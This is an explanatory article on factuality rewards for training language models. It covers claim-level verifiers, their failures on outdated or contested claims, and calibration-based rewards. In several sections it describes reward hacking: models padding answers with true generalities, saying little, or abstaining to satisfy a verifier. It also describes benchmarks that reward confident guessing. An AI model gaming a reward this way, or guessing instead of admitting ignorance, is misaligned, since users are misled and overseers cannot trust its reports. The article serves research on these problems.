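# Rewarding factual accuracy when facts are contested, outdated or still changing

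## What a factuality reward is and which claims it handles badly

A factuality reward is a score that developers use to train a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The score rises when the factual claims in the model's answer pass a check. A separate program or model, called the verifier, compares each claim with a reference, which may be an answer key, an encyclopedia or documents from a search engine. Developers use these rewards because language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and human fact-checkers are too slow and expensive to read everything a model writes during training.

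The reward rests on the assumptions that each claim has a settled answer and that the reference holds the current one. These are reasonable for a composer's birthplace, but they fail for a count that goes up every year, a medical question on which trials disagree, or a statistic that rival parties calculate differently.

### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. For language models, Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes a loop. The model writes answers to a batch of questions, a scoring program grades them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine which word comes next. In its simplest form the adjustment is:

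change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(answer | question)

Here π(answer | question) is the probability that the model gives this answer to this question, ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability, and Ψ is a score for how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The loop then repeats, often over thousands or millions of batches.

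A score between 0 and 1 is never negative, so some training methods compare answers with one another. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on this kind of reward. They had the model write a group of answers to each question, then subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score. Suppose four answers score 1.0, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the best answer receives +0.25, the worst receives −0.25, and the other two receive 0. The update carries no information about why an answer scored well, so if the verifier mislabels a claim, training moves the model towards the wrong answer as effectively as if the label were correct.

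### The claim-by-claim check

The usual way of scoring a long answer goes back to *FActScore*, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed to measure models rather than to train them. They noted that a long answer is rarely true or false as a whole. Even a single sentence often mixes true and false information, as 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote for them did. They therefore used the atomic claim, a short statement with one piece of information, as their unit.

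In the automated version of the check, a language model splits each sentence of the answer into atomic claims. For each claim, a retrieval program fetches the five most relevant passages from the reference, in this case the Wikipedia page of the person whose biography is being checked. Another language model receives the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?", and its reply determines whether the claim is labelled supported or not supported. The score is the fraction of claims labelled supported. When human annotators did the labelling, the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%.

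"Not supported" can mean either that Wikipedia contradicts the claim or that it contains nothing about it. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three. The reference was a snapshot of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023. By design, the method determines only whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

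Min and colleagues stated that their method assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim counts equally, and that passages in the source don't conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair roughly meets these conditions, and they said the method doesn't apply to debatable facts or to sources that often contradict each other. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which rebuilds the tool with open models, repeats these assumptions. Even biographies don't quite meet them. Pairs of annotators agreed on about 91% of labels, but about 70% of their disagreements arose because the claim itself was open to debate.

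Later tools extended the procedure beyond biographies. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search results and told the extracting model to skip advice, fiction and subjective opinion. They merged "inconclusive" claims, which include those that some results support and others contradict, with "contradicted" claims under a single "unsupported" label. This was defensible on their data, since only 7 of 320 hand-checked claims had evidence on both sides, but the 320 claims came from general questions and nobody had picked them for being in dispute. Merging the labels matters for training because Chen and colleagues built their reward on a faster version of *VERISCORE*.

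Verifiers from 2026 differ in the labels they use. *EAVer* (2026) still returns only "supported" or "unsupported". It also instructs the verifier to search only when it is less than highly confident about at least one claim in a related group, so an outdated figure could pass without a search if the verifier is highly confident in it. *ElementCheck* (2026) labels a claim with evidence on both sides "not enough evidence", even though there may be a great deal of evidence. AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset that *From Verdict to Process* (2026) uses to train a verifier, has a separate label for conflicting evidence. Even with that label, someone still has to decide how much reward a claim with conflicting evidence should receive.

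### One answer, four claims

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for some facts to start a classroom discussion and receives this: "The Titanic set sail on 10 April 1912. Same-sex marriage is legal in 35 countries. Intermittent fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes. Norland's lavish welfare system costs each taxpayer 900 crowns a year." The answer is made up, and so is Norland, but the other topics come from real search queries that Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected in *DRAGged into Conflicts* to study disagreement between web pages.

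The verifier's result depends on how it treats mixed evidence. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a FActScore-style check may pass a claim if one document supports it. Under Song and colleagues' rule, a claim fails if one result contradicts it. The table applies both rules to the same set of reference pages, collected when the marriage count was 35.

| Claim | What the reference contains | Label if one supporting page is enough | Label if one contradiction is too many |
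|---|---|---|---|
| The Titanic set sail on 10 April 1912 | Pages that agree on the date | Supported | Supported |
| Same-sex marriage is legal in 35 countries | One page, accurate when written | Supported | Supported |
| Fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes | Two passages in favour, one advising against it | Supported | Not supported |
| Norland's lavish welfare system costs each taxpayer 900 crowns a year | A ministry figure of 900 crowns and a university figure of 400 | Supported | Not supported |
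| Score | | 4/4 = 1.0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Only the Titanic label can be trusted. The marriage claim passes under both rules because the reference is as old as the claim. Other pages in Cattan and colleagues' collection give 37 or 38, depending on when they were written. If the model had written 38, the verifier would have found no support for it, and the answer would have scored 0.75 instead of 1.0 under the lenient rule. In a training group that contained both versions, the update would favour the outdated number.

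The passages on fasting that Cattan and colleagues reproduce include one about a few small human studies that found weight loss and lower insulin needs, and another that advises people with diabetes against the diet. Either label is misleading here, because "supported" leaves out the warning and "not supported" puts the claim in the same category as one that was made up.

The Norland figures disagree because the ministry counts gross spending, while the university subtracts the taxes that recipients pay. A verifier that passes the 900 accepts one way of counting, and one that fails it treats a legitimate official figure as an error. The word "lavish" is a separate problem, since no statistic can confirm it. If the extracting model follows Song and colleagues' instruction to skip opinions, the adjective is dropped before the check, and the model being trained can keep using it without penalty.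 FActScore extracts everything, so the adjective could become a claim of its own, and a newspaper column might "support" it. Min and colleagues found a similar problem when they examined 30 unsupported claims from the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI. Five were subjective, often because the chatbot had copied a writer's opinion from Wikipedia as if it were fact.

### Why the labels go wrong

The failures in the table have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

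Sometimes a claim was true when the reference recorded it but is no longer true, as with the marriage count. Research datasets have this problem too. Liu and colleagues examined 50 apparent errors of their own tool by hand and traced 28 to faulty labels in the data, including outdated answers.

Sometimes the fact stayed the same and the experts revised their view of it. Wikipedia's page on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, and people widely credit him with inventing the metal detector. Min and colleagues note that he was later found to have commercialised the device rather than invented it. Adding a date keeps the marriage claim true, as in "35 countries in early 2024", but it can't correct the claim about Fischer, which was wrong even when a reference supported it.

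The evidence may also be mixed, with no agreed view yet. This happens with fasting, but also with some mundane facts. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions whose writers had to choose answers that were indisputable and would never change. They still estimated that about 3% of the items were faulty. One of the more common reasons was that reputable sources contradict each other, for instance on the date when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

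In other cases the wording carries a value judgement, as "lavish" does. More evidence would not help there.

Finally, the model may not know the answer. One SimpleQA question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The undisputed answer is Michio Sugeno, so a model that names someone else does not know it. This is the only cause on the list that amounts to ignorance, and the only one that the claim-by-claim check detects well. The causes can overlap, because a model whose training data ends before a change will not know about it. But a stale reference would penalise even a fully informed model.

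Published classifications differ slightly. Cattan and colleagues had annotators sort 458 queries by how the search results related to one another. They found no conflict in 161, compatible partial answers in 115, conflicting opinions or research in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5. Because they chose many of the queries for their tendency to produce conflict, the figures do not measure how common each type is in ordinary use. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts questions by why a model should hold back from a definite answer: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjectivity, missing context and unclear intent. Neither scheme has a separate category for revised expert views, so they are easy to confuse with ordinary changes in the world.

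### Calibration, hedging and abstention

Several proposals for improving the reward depend on how much certainty a model expresses. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In Wei and colleagues' example, a perfectly calibrated model is right on 75% of the questions where it states 75% confidence. Hedging is any wording or number that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "probably" or "60%". Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues use the term more broadly to include caveats and partial answers, which would make many hedged answers count as abstentions.

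Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence on ten of them and gets nine right, and states 60% on the other ten and gets six right. It has 15 correct answers and is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. A second model also gets 15 right but states 90% every time, so its confidence exceeds its 75% accuracy by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average size of this gap over groups of answers, weighted by the number of answers in each group. It is 0 for the first model and 0.15 for the second.

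A correctness-only reward, which gives 1 for a match with the reference and 0 for anything else, scores both models at 15 points. Telling them apart requires a measure such as the Brier score, which compares each stated confidence with the outcome. If the first model abstains on the ten questions where it was only 60% sure, it avoids four errors, but its reward drops from 15 to 9.

Other scoring rules treat abstentions differently. FActScore leaves them out of the average. SimpleQA grades them separately as "not attempted", but it marks an answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect even if the model adds that it is not totally sure.

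Confidence is also an awkward way to express disagreement among studies. If a model assigns 60% confidence to the claim that fasting benefits people with diabetes, a reader can't tell whether the model learned a settled result poorly or accurately represents an unsettled field. In the second case, it could assign 95% confidence to the claim that the studies disagree.

The main views on what to reward in such cases are these:

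- The reward should follow whatever a good reference supports, with better references as the remedy for errors.
- It should favour stated confidence that matches accuracy, along with admissions of ignorance where the model does not know.
- The verifier should judge each claim by the date to which it applies.
- Where informed sources disagree, the reward should go to an accurate account of the disagreement, including how lopsided it is.
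- On political questions, the model should follow the evidence even when the result favours one side.
- On those same questions, the model should stay neutral between the sides.

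## The case for rewarding whatever a reference supports

The simplest policy for a factuality reward is to choose a good reference, reward whatever it supports and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. Supporters of this policy claim that a fixed standard works better than the alternatives, and there is experimental evidence for this.

One alternative is to let a language model judge the general quality of answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with several rewards, including another model's quality rating from 0 to 10. Training with this rating raised the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. Two rewards that compared answers with web pages lowered it to 40.6% and 37.5%. The quality ratings depended more on thoroughness than on accuracy. When the researchers corrected a factual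 error in one answer, its rating rose by only 0.1.

Human checkers are another alternative, but they are expensive. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen and colleagues at Meta, cites an estimate of $4 to verify one long answer by hand. The training run scored four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, so a single pass would have cost about $64,000 to check by hand. The program the team used instead checks an answer in under five seconds on average.

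A reference also keeps arguments about the score short. If a developer and a critic disagree about a label, they can open the reference and read it. If the reward makes exceptions for contested claims, somebody has to decide which claims are contested, and people can argue over that decision as easily as over the claims. If the reference turns out to be wrong, the developer can replace it without redesigning the reward.

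### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have made the problem more pressing. Chen and colleagues found that two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable models without the reasoning step. The hallucination rate here is the share of claims that the verifier does not find supported. The team suspected that training on mathematics and code had neglected facts, and designed a reward to correct this:

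reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a comparison answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the verifier labels supported. The first term is close to the answer's precision, the fraction of its claims that are supported. The second term rewards detail. The third rewards relevance, using a language model to compare the answer with one from the model before training. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

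The precision and detail terms conflict. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91 for precision, while one with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, scores 0.78. With λ at 0.01, the detail term barely changes these scores. With λ at 0.1, the longer answer scores slightly higher overall, 1.16 to 1.15, despite its ten unsupported claims.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and tested it on six sets of questions that need long answers. The average share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, which is the 23.1-point fall in hallucination rate that the paper reports. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and a judge model preferred the new answers to the old ones 54.4% of the time. These results come from training with λ set to 0, which removes the detail term. With all three terms active and λ at 0.01, the hallucination rate fell by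 22.1 points and there were 32.8 supported claims per answer.

Simpler versions of the reward show why it needed a relevance term. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. Training on precision alone brought the share of supported claims to 69.7%, but the judge preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term without the relevance term produced the highest precision of any version, 74.5%, but the model padded its answers with true generalities, and the judge preferred them only 36.9% of the time, the lowest rate.

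Chen and colleagues also warn that a precision-only reward encourages very short answers, since one true fact is easier to produce than 50. In their precision-only run, however, the number of supported claims went up. The "+ 1" in the first term may have contributed to this. The team added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means an answer with a single true claim earns only 0.5.

These gains are large, but the final evaluation used the original *VERISCORE*, the same kind of check as the training reward, and no human validated the results. A model that had learned to repeat an outdated figure from the web would have scored well in both training and evaluation.

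### Failing the whole answer for one contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues wanted a reward that was harder to game. They took questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and searched Google with the answer that accompanied each question. They saved up to ten web pages per question and discarded any question with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and a larger model checks the whole answer against them for contradictions. The answer scores 0 if the model finds any and 1 if it doesn't. Because the method doesn't extract atomic claims, it is two to four times faster than a reward based on *VERISCORE*.

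"I don't know" scores 1 because it contradicts nothing, and this accounts for much of the main result. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of the total on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The paper describes this as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but those figures are percentage points. The relative falls were about 62% and 43%.

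After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. When the researchers made it guess on PopQA, it got 20.6% right, against 20.2% before training, so it had learned hardly any new facts. Instead, it had learned to hold back answers that would probably have been wrong, and its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. This helps users, who can look elsewhere after an "I don't know" but may act on a wrong answer.

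Long answers improved in a similar way. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also kept nearly all of its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, whereas a *VERISCORE* reward cut it from 54.7 to 42.2.

However, the reward penalises only contradictions, so an invented detail goes unpenalised if none of the saved pages mentions the subject. A model can also satisfy the reward by saying little. In one run, the researchers weakened the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, and the model began to write brief, uninformative answers.

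### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A reasoning model can reach a correct answer through invented steps, and a reward based only on the answer will reinforce those steps. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore also rewards the fraction of claims in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports, measured with a FActScore-style check. A correct final answer adds 2 points, declining to answer adds 1, and a wrong answer subtracts 1. Correct formatting adds another point, and bad formatting subtracts one.

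In a test of a seven-billion-parameter model on 300 SimpleQA questions, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and refusals doubled from 20.3% to 40.7%. Right answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions, so the net improvement came entirely from refusals replacing wrong answers.

It is also doubtful how much of this came from checking the reasoning. The table shows the results of training the same model with different parts of the reward.

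| Parts of the reward | Wrong answers on SimpleQA | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and reasoning check | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and final answer | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, with refusals costing a point | 78.7% | 20.3% |

Adding the reasoning check to the format reward made wrong answers more common. Adding it to the other two parts lowered the error rate by three percentage points, or nine questions. On a Chinese version of the test, the same addition raised errors from 41.0% to 58.3%. Most of the benefit came from rewarding the model for declining to answer. The reasoning check did help with reasoning, since adding it to the format reward raised accuracy on GPQA from 39.4% to 47.5%. But the evidence that it reduces false answers is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

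### Using the model's own knowledge

Searching for evidence during training is slow, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moves that work to an earlier stage. Its method, KLCF, starts from the base model, which is the model before any reward training, and aims to make the trained model's answers include more of the base model's existing knowledge and fewer claims beyond it.

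The base model writes eight answers to each question. A verifier then checks each claim in them against a copy of Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or "not enough info". The supported claims, minus duplicates and minor points, become a checklist of about 11 items per question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a second model to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

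Nobody consults Wikipedia again during reinforcement learning. The reward rises as an answer covers more of the checklist and falls if the answer contradicts a checklist item. The reward also includes the second model's average estimate for all the claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist.

Li and colleagues report that computing the reward takes 127 seconds per training step, against 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore. Preparing the checklists takes about 20 hours. By their figures, a first run of 100 steps takes about 26 hours including this preparation, compared with 32 for the FActScore reward. Later runs take about six hours because they can reuse the checklists.

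Training improved both precision and coverage. The FActScore of a model with 14 billion parameters rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, a test of long answers, a measure of how many supported claims an answer contains rose from 0.61 to 0.78. Both parts of the reward were necessary, because training on the truth estimates alone raised the FActScore to 69.6% but cut the coverage measure on another test from 0.66 to 0.37. The estimates are also sometimes wrong, as the second model correctly classified 83% of claims on a test set with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims.

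### Expired and disputed claims

The four rewards reduce invention by different routes, and they also treat expired and disputed claims differently.

| Reward | Reference during training | Date of the reference | A claim with evidence on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Google Search results | The day of the search | Counts as unsupported, if the faster checker keeps *VERISCORE*'s rule |
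| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Up to ten saved web pages per question | The day the team saved them, before training | One contradiction gives the whole answer 0 |
| Ren and colleagues | English Wikipedia, for the reasoning steps | 1 November 2023 | The verifier must choose 1 or 0 |
| Li and colleagues | A checklist and a scoring model, both built from the base model's claims | Wikipedia as of July 2025 | "Not enough info" if the verifier can't decide, which keeps the claim out of both |

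Only the live search can pick up a change that happens during training. *KnowRL* also takes its questions from collections published in 2013, 2016 and 2019, so some of their answers may have been out of date even before the Wikipedia copy was made.

Suppose the base model in KLCF learned an expired fact, that same-sex marriage is legal in 35 countries, while the July 2025 copy of Wikipedia gives 38. The verifier refutes 35, so the old number stays off the checklist and becomes an example of a false claim. This is an improvement over relying on the base model alone. But 38 can't reach the checklist either, because the base model never wrote it. The second model may not help, since it is told to answer "False" if a claim contains errors or goes beyond its knowledge. A correct new figure could therefore score as badly as an invented one, which makes leaving the number out the safest choice for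 the trained model.

A change after July 2025 would do more damage. If the count rose to 39, a base model that had learned 38 would still have 38 on its checklist, and training would reward it for repeating the old number. Li and colleagues call the checklists permanently reusable. Reuse saves work for a fixed fact, such as a composer's birthplace, but when a count changes, it carries the error into every later run. They acknowledge that the base model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong and that their method could reinforce its mistakes. They offer the Wikipedia check as a partial remedy and say they meant the model to express what it had learned, not to learn new facts.

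The all-or-nothing reward has more trouble with disputes. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question about what Norland's welfare system costs each taxpayer. Three give the ministry's figure of 900 crowns, and one says "I don't know". The saved pages include the university's figure of 400, so the three answers that give a figure each contradict a page and score 0, while the abstention scores 1. The group average is 0.25, which puts the abstention 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training then moves the model towards saying it doesn't know a figure that it does know and that a ministry publishes. A better answer would give both figures and their sources. It would contradict neither page, but it would score 1, the same as the abstention, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer it.

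When the supported claims for a question conflict, KLCF's prompt for building the checklist specifies the wording "Some evidence suggests [...], while others indicate [...]". One checklist item could then include both Norland figures, and an answer that reported both would earn credit. But the wording is the same whether the evidence is evenly split or overwhelmingly on one side, so it could also teach a model false balance.

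### Training only on questions with one stable answer

Defenders of reference-based rewards usually reply that questions with contested or changing answers should stay out of training. Wei and colleagues filtered such questions out of SimpleQA, and a developer could filter training questions the same way.

The filter first requires each question to be worded so that it has only one correct answer. A question can't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct. It has to ask which city or which company. A question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* has to name the season. A second person then answers each question without seeing the first person's answer. The question is kept only if the two answers match, their sources include at least two different websites, and the second person agrees that the answer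 is indisputable and won't change. When a third person answered 1,000 of the kept questions, 94.4% of the answers matched the key.

With the filter, the answer key can be years old and still be right, so a mismatch nearly always means that the model made a mistake. The filter also makes rewards for abstention easier to defend, because when a question has a settled answer, "I don't know" reflects the model's ignorance rather than a gap in human knowledge. This is a strong argument for using the filter when teaching a model to stop inventing prizewinners and release dates.

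Filtering out contested and changing facts means the model never practises handling them. Wei and colleagues banned questions containing "as of 2023" because they found the phrase contrived, so a model trained only on the remaining questions has no reason to learn to put a date on a changing fact. The filter also removes disputes and ambiguous wording, so the model never has to report a disagreement or ask what the user means. It learns to give the answer or admit ignorance, and neither is a good response to someone with diabetes who asks whether fasting is beneficial.

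Habits from training can spread to other kinds of question. Ren and colleagues used mainly English sources, yet wrong answers on the Chinese test fell from 68.3% to 58.3%, and refusals rose. They interpret this as a general habit of verification. A model may also apply habits it learned on settled questions to unsettled ones, although that is a much bigger step than a change of language.

Filtering questions doesn't filter the claims in long answers, either. For example, Li and colleagues use the test question "Who is lawyer Amal Clooney?" Her birthplace won't change, but a full answer also covers her current work and her family, which may change.

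### A separate label for undecidable claims

Real users ask many questions that a strict filter would remove. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, built a test of 1,000 questions from real chatbot conversations, and the most common requests in it include travel itineraries, medical questions and recommendations for graphics cards. Instead of excluding claims that are hard to settle, they gave them a label of their own. Their verifier searches Google in up to five rounds and marks each claim supported, unsupported or undecidable. It then calculates a hallucination score, where higher is worse:

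hallucination score = (unsupported claims + 0.5 × undecidable claims) / √(all verifiable claims)

"Undecidable" covers claims that lack context, that current web searches can't verify, or that may come from outdated training data. Suppose the verifier labels the Titanic and marriage claims in the classroom answer supported and the fasting and Norland claims undecidable. The answer then scores (0 + 0.5 × 2)/√4 = 0.5. If the last two claims had been inventions that the evidence refuted, it would have scored 1.0.

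The label also catches loaded wording. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B made fewer unsupported claims than the smaller 70B version, but its overall precision was similar or lower. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues traced this to its tendency to use adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known", which tended to make claims undecidable. The word "lavish" in the Norland sentence could therefore count against the model here.

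It is unclear whether half a penalty is the right amount. The researchers chose it after a manual analysis, and their verifier's labels correlated better with human judgements than those of three other methods. But the human annotators had only two labels, "factual" and "other", and "other" included both refuted claims and claims that nobody could settle, so we can't use their judgements to check whether the verifier separates the two correctly.

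*FactBench* is a test, not a training reward. If a developer used its score as a penalty in training, taking a side on fasting would bring half the penalty of inventing a fact, but leaving the subject out would bring none, so the model would still gain by avoiding disputed topics. A sentence saying that studies disagree could escape the penalty if the verifier found a page describing the disagreement.

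## The case for rewarding calibrated confidence and admitted ignorance

Even a perfect reference doesn't determine what a model should do when it doesn't know the answer. A reward based only on correctness encourages it to guess. Supporters of calibrated rewards want the score to depend on how sure the model is as well as on whether it is right. Some would penalise wrong answers so that "I don't know" can score better than a guess. Others ask the model to state its confidence as a number and score that too.

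### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace such answers to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. The researchers prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

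Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. But developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. A randomly guessed day of the year has about one chance in 365 of being right, so a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing scores better on average at any confidence above zero. If two models have the same knowledge and only one admits ignorance, the one that always guesses will rank higher.

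Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though its grading instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score below a fair answer with invented details. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

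OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the paper, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid false statements by abstaining.

### Announcing the penalty in advance

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which the instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

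The penalty looks odd, but it follows from the threshold. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better exactly when this expression is positive. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, meaning that the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

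With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The preprint gives 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score rises to 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary accuracy grading.

With t at 0.75, the model that was 90% sure of ten answers and 60% sure of ten others scores higher if it abstains on the harder ten. Each wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering everything earns 15 − 5 × 3 = 0, and abstaining on the harder ten earns 9 − 3 = 6. Under the correctness-only reward, the same abstentions lowered its score from 15 to 9.

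Exams for humans have long used such penalties, including Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions for two reasons. First, the right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies with the user and the application, so developers are unlikely to agree on one figure. Second, if the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains more often will score better under some penalties and one that guesses more often will score better under others, whereas a model that can read the threshold can adapt to it. They also want to add the rule to benchmarks that developers already care about, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a separate test for hallucination would have little influence while the main tests reward guessing.

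The rule can be used to reward models in training as well as to score them on tests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They drew a random threshold for each training question and put it in the prompt. The method failed in preliminary runs on mathematics problems. The model refused at about the same rate whatever the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where guessing could not reduce its reward. A later method may do better; *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports fine control over the target and calibration competitive with other approaches.

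### Three possible scores

A simpler option is to use one threshold throughout training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the threshold rule with t at 0.5, so a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The middle value matters because training compares the answers in a group with one another. Suppose a model attempts a question four times, gets it wrong three times and abstains once. If every response except a correct answer earns −1, all four attempts score the same, and training does not favour the abstention. If abstaining earns the middle value of 0, the group average is −0.75, which puts the abstention 0.75 above the average and the wrong answers 0.25 below it. A correct answer would still score higher than the abstention, so training also encourages the model to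 answer when it can.

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. The table shows results on CRAG's test questions. The abstention figures are 100% minus the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 for correct, −1 for anything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
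| +1, 0 and −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The paper's main measure is a "truthfulness" score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. It rose from 5.3 to 37.2 with the three-valued reward and to 20.8 with the two-valued one. Because this score is the average of the three-valued reward, a model trained on that reward has an advantage. The raw counts are more informative. The three-valued reward lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and halved the share of wrong ones. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the model trained with the two-valued reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

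Without retrieved documents, the model mostly learned to abstain. On average across four sets of questions, correct answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, and wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%.

Changing the score for abstention changes how confident the model should be before it answers. If "I don't know" earns half a point, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If it loses half a point, the threshold is 25%. As expected, the model abstained more on CRAG with the reward (33.7%) than with the penalty (15.4%). *KnowRL* gives the final answer 2 points if it is correct, 1 if the model abstains and −1 if it is wrong, so its threshold is two-thirds. Anyone who sets these scores is deciding how cautious the model should be, even if they think of them as technical settings.

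### Scoring the confidence itself

An abstention tells the user that the model's confidence was below the threshold, but not how far below. An answer is just as vague, since at a threshold of 0.5 a model behaves the same way at 51% confidence and at 99%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had the model state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

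reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950 to grade predictions such as "70% chance of rain".

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

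Damani and colleagues prove that under this reward, whatever answer the model gives, it earns most on average by stating the true probability that the answer is right. They also prove that if the model does state true probabilities, it earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both can be checked with a little algebra. Let p be the probability that the answer is right and q the stated confidence. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p, so:

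expected reward = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term penalizes stating anything other than p, and it is zero when q = p. That leaves p², which grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right. So there is never a reason to give a worse answer or to misstate confidence in a good one.

In the 20-question example, a model that states 90% confidence where it is right 90% of the time, and 60% where it is right 60% of the time, earns 11.7 points. A model with the same 15 right answers that always states 90% earns 10.8. The correctness-only reward gave both models 15 points.

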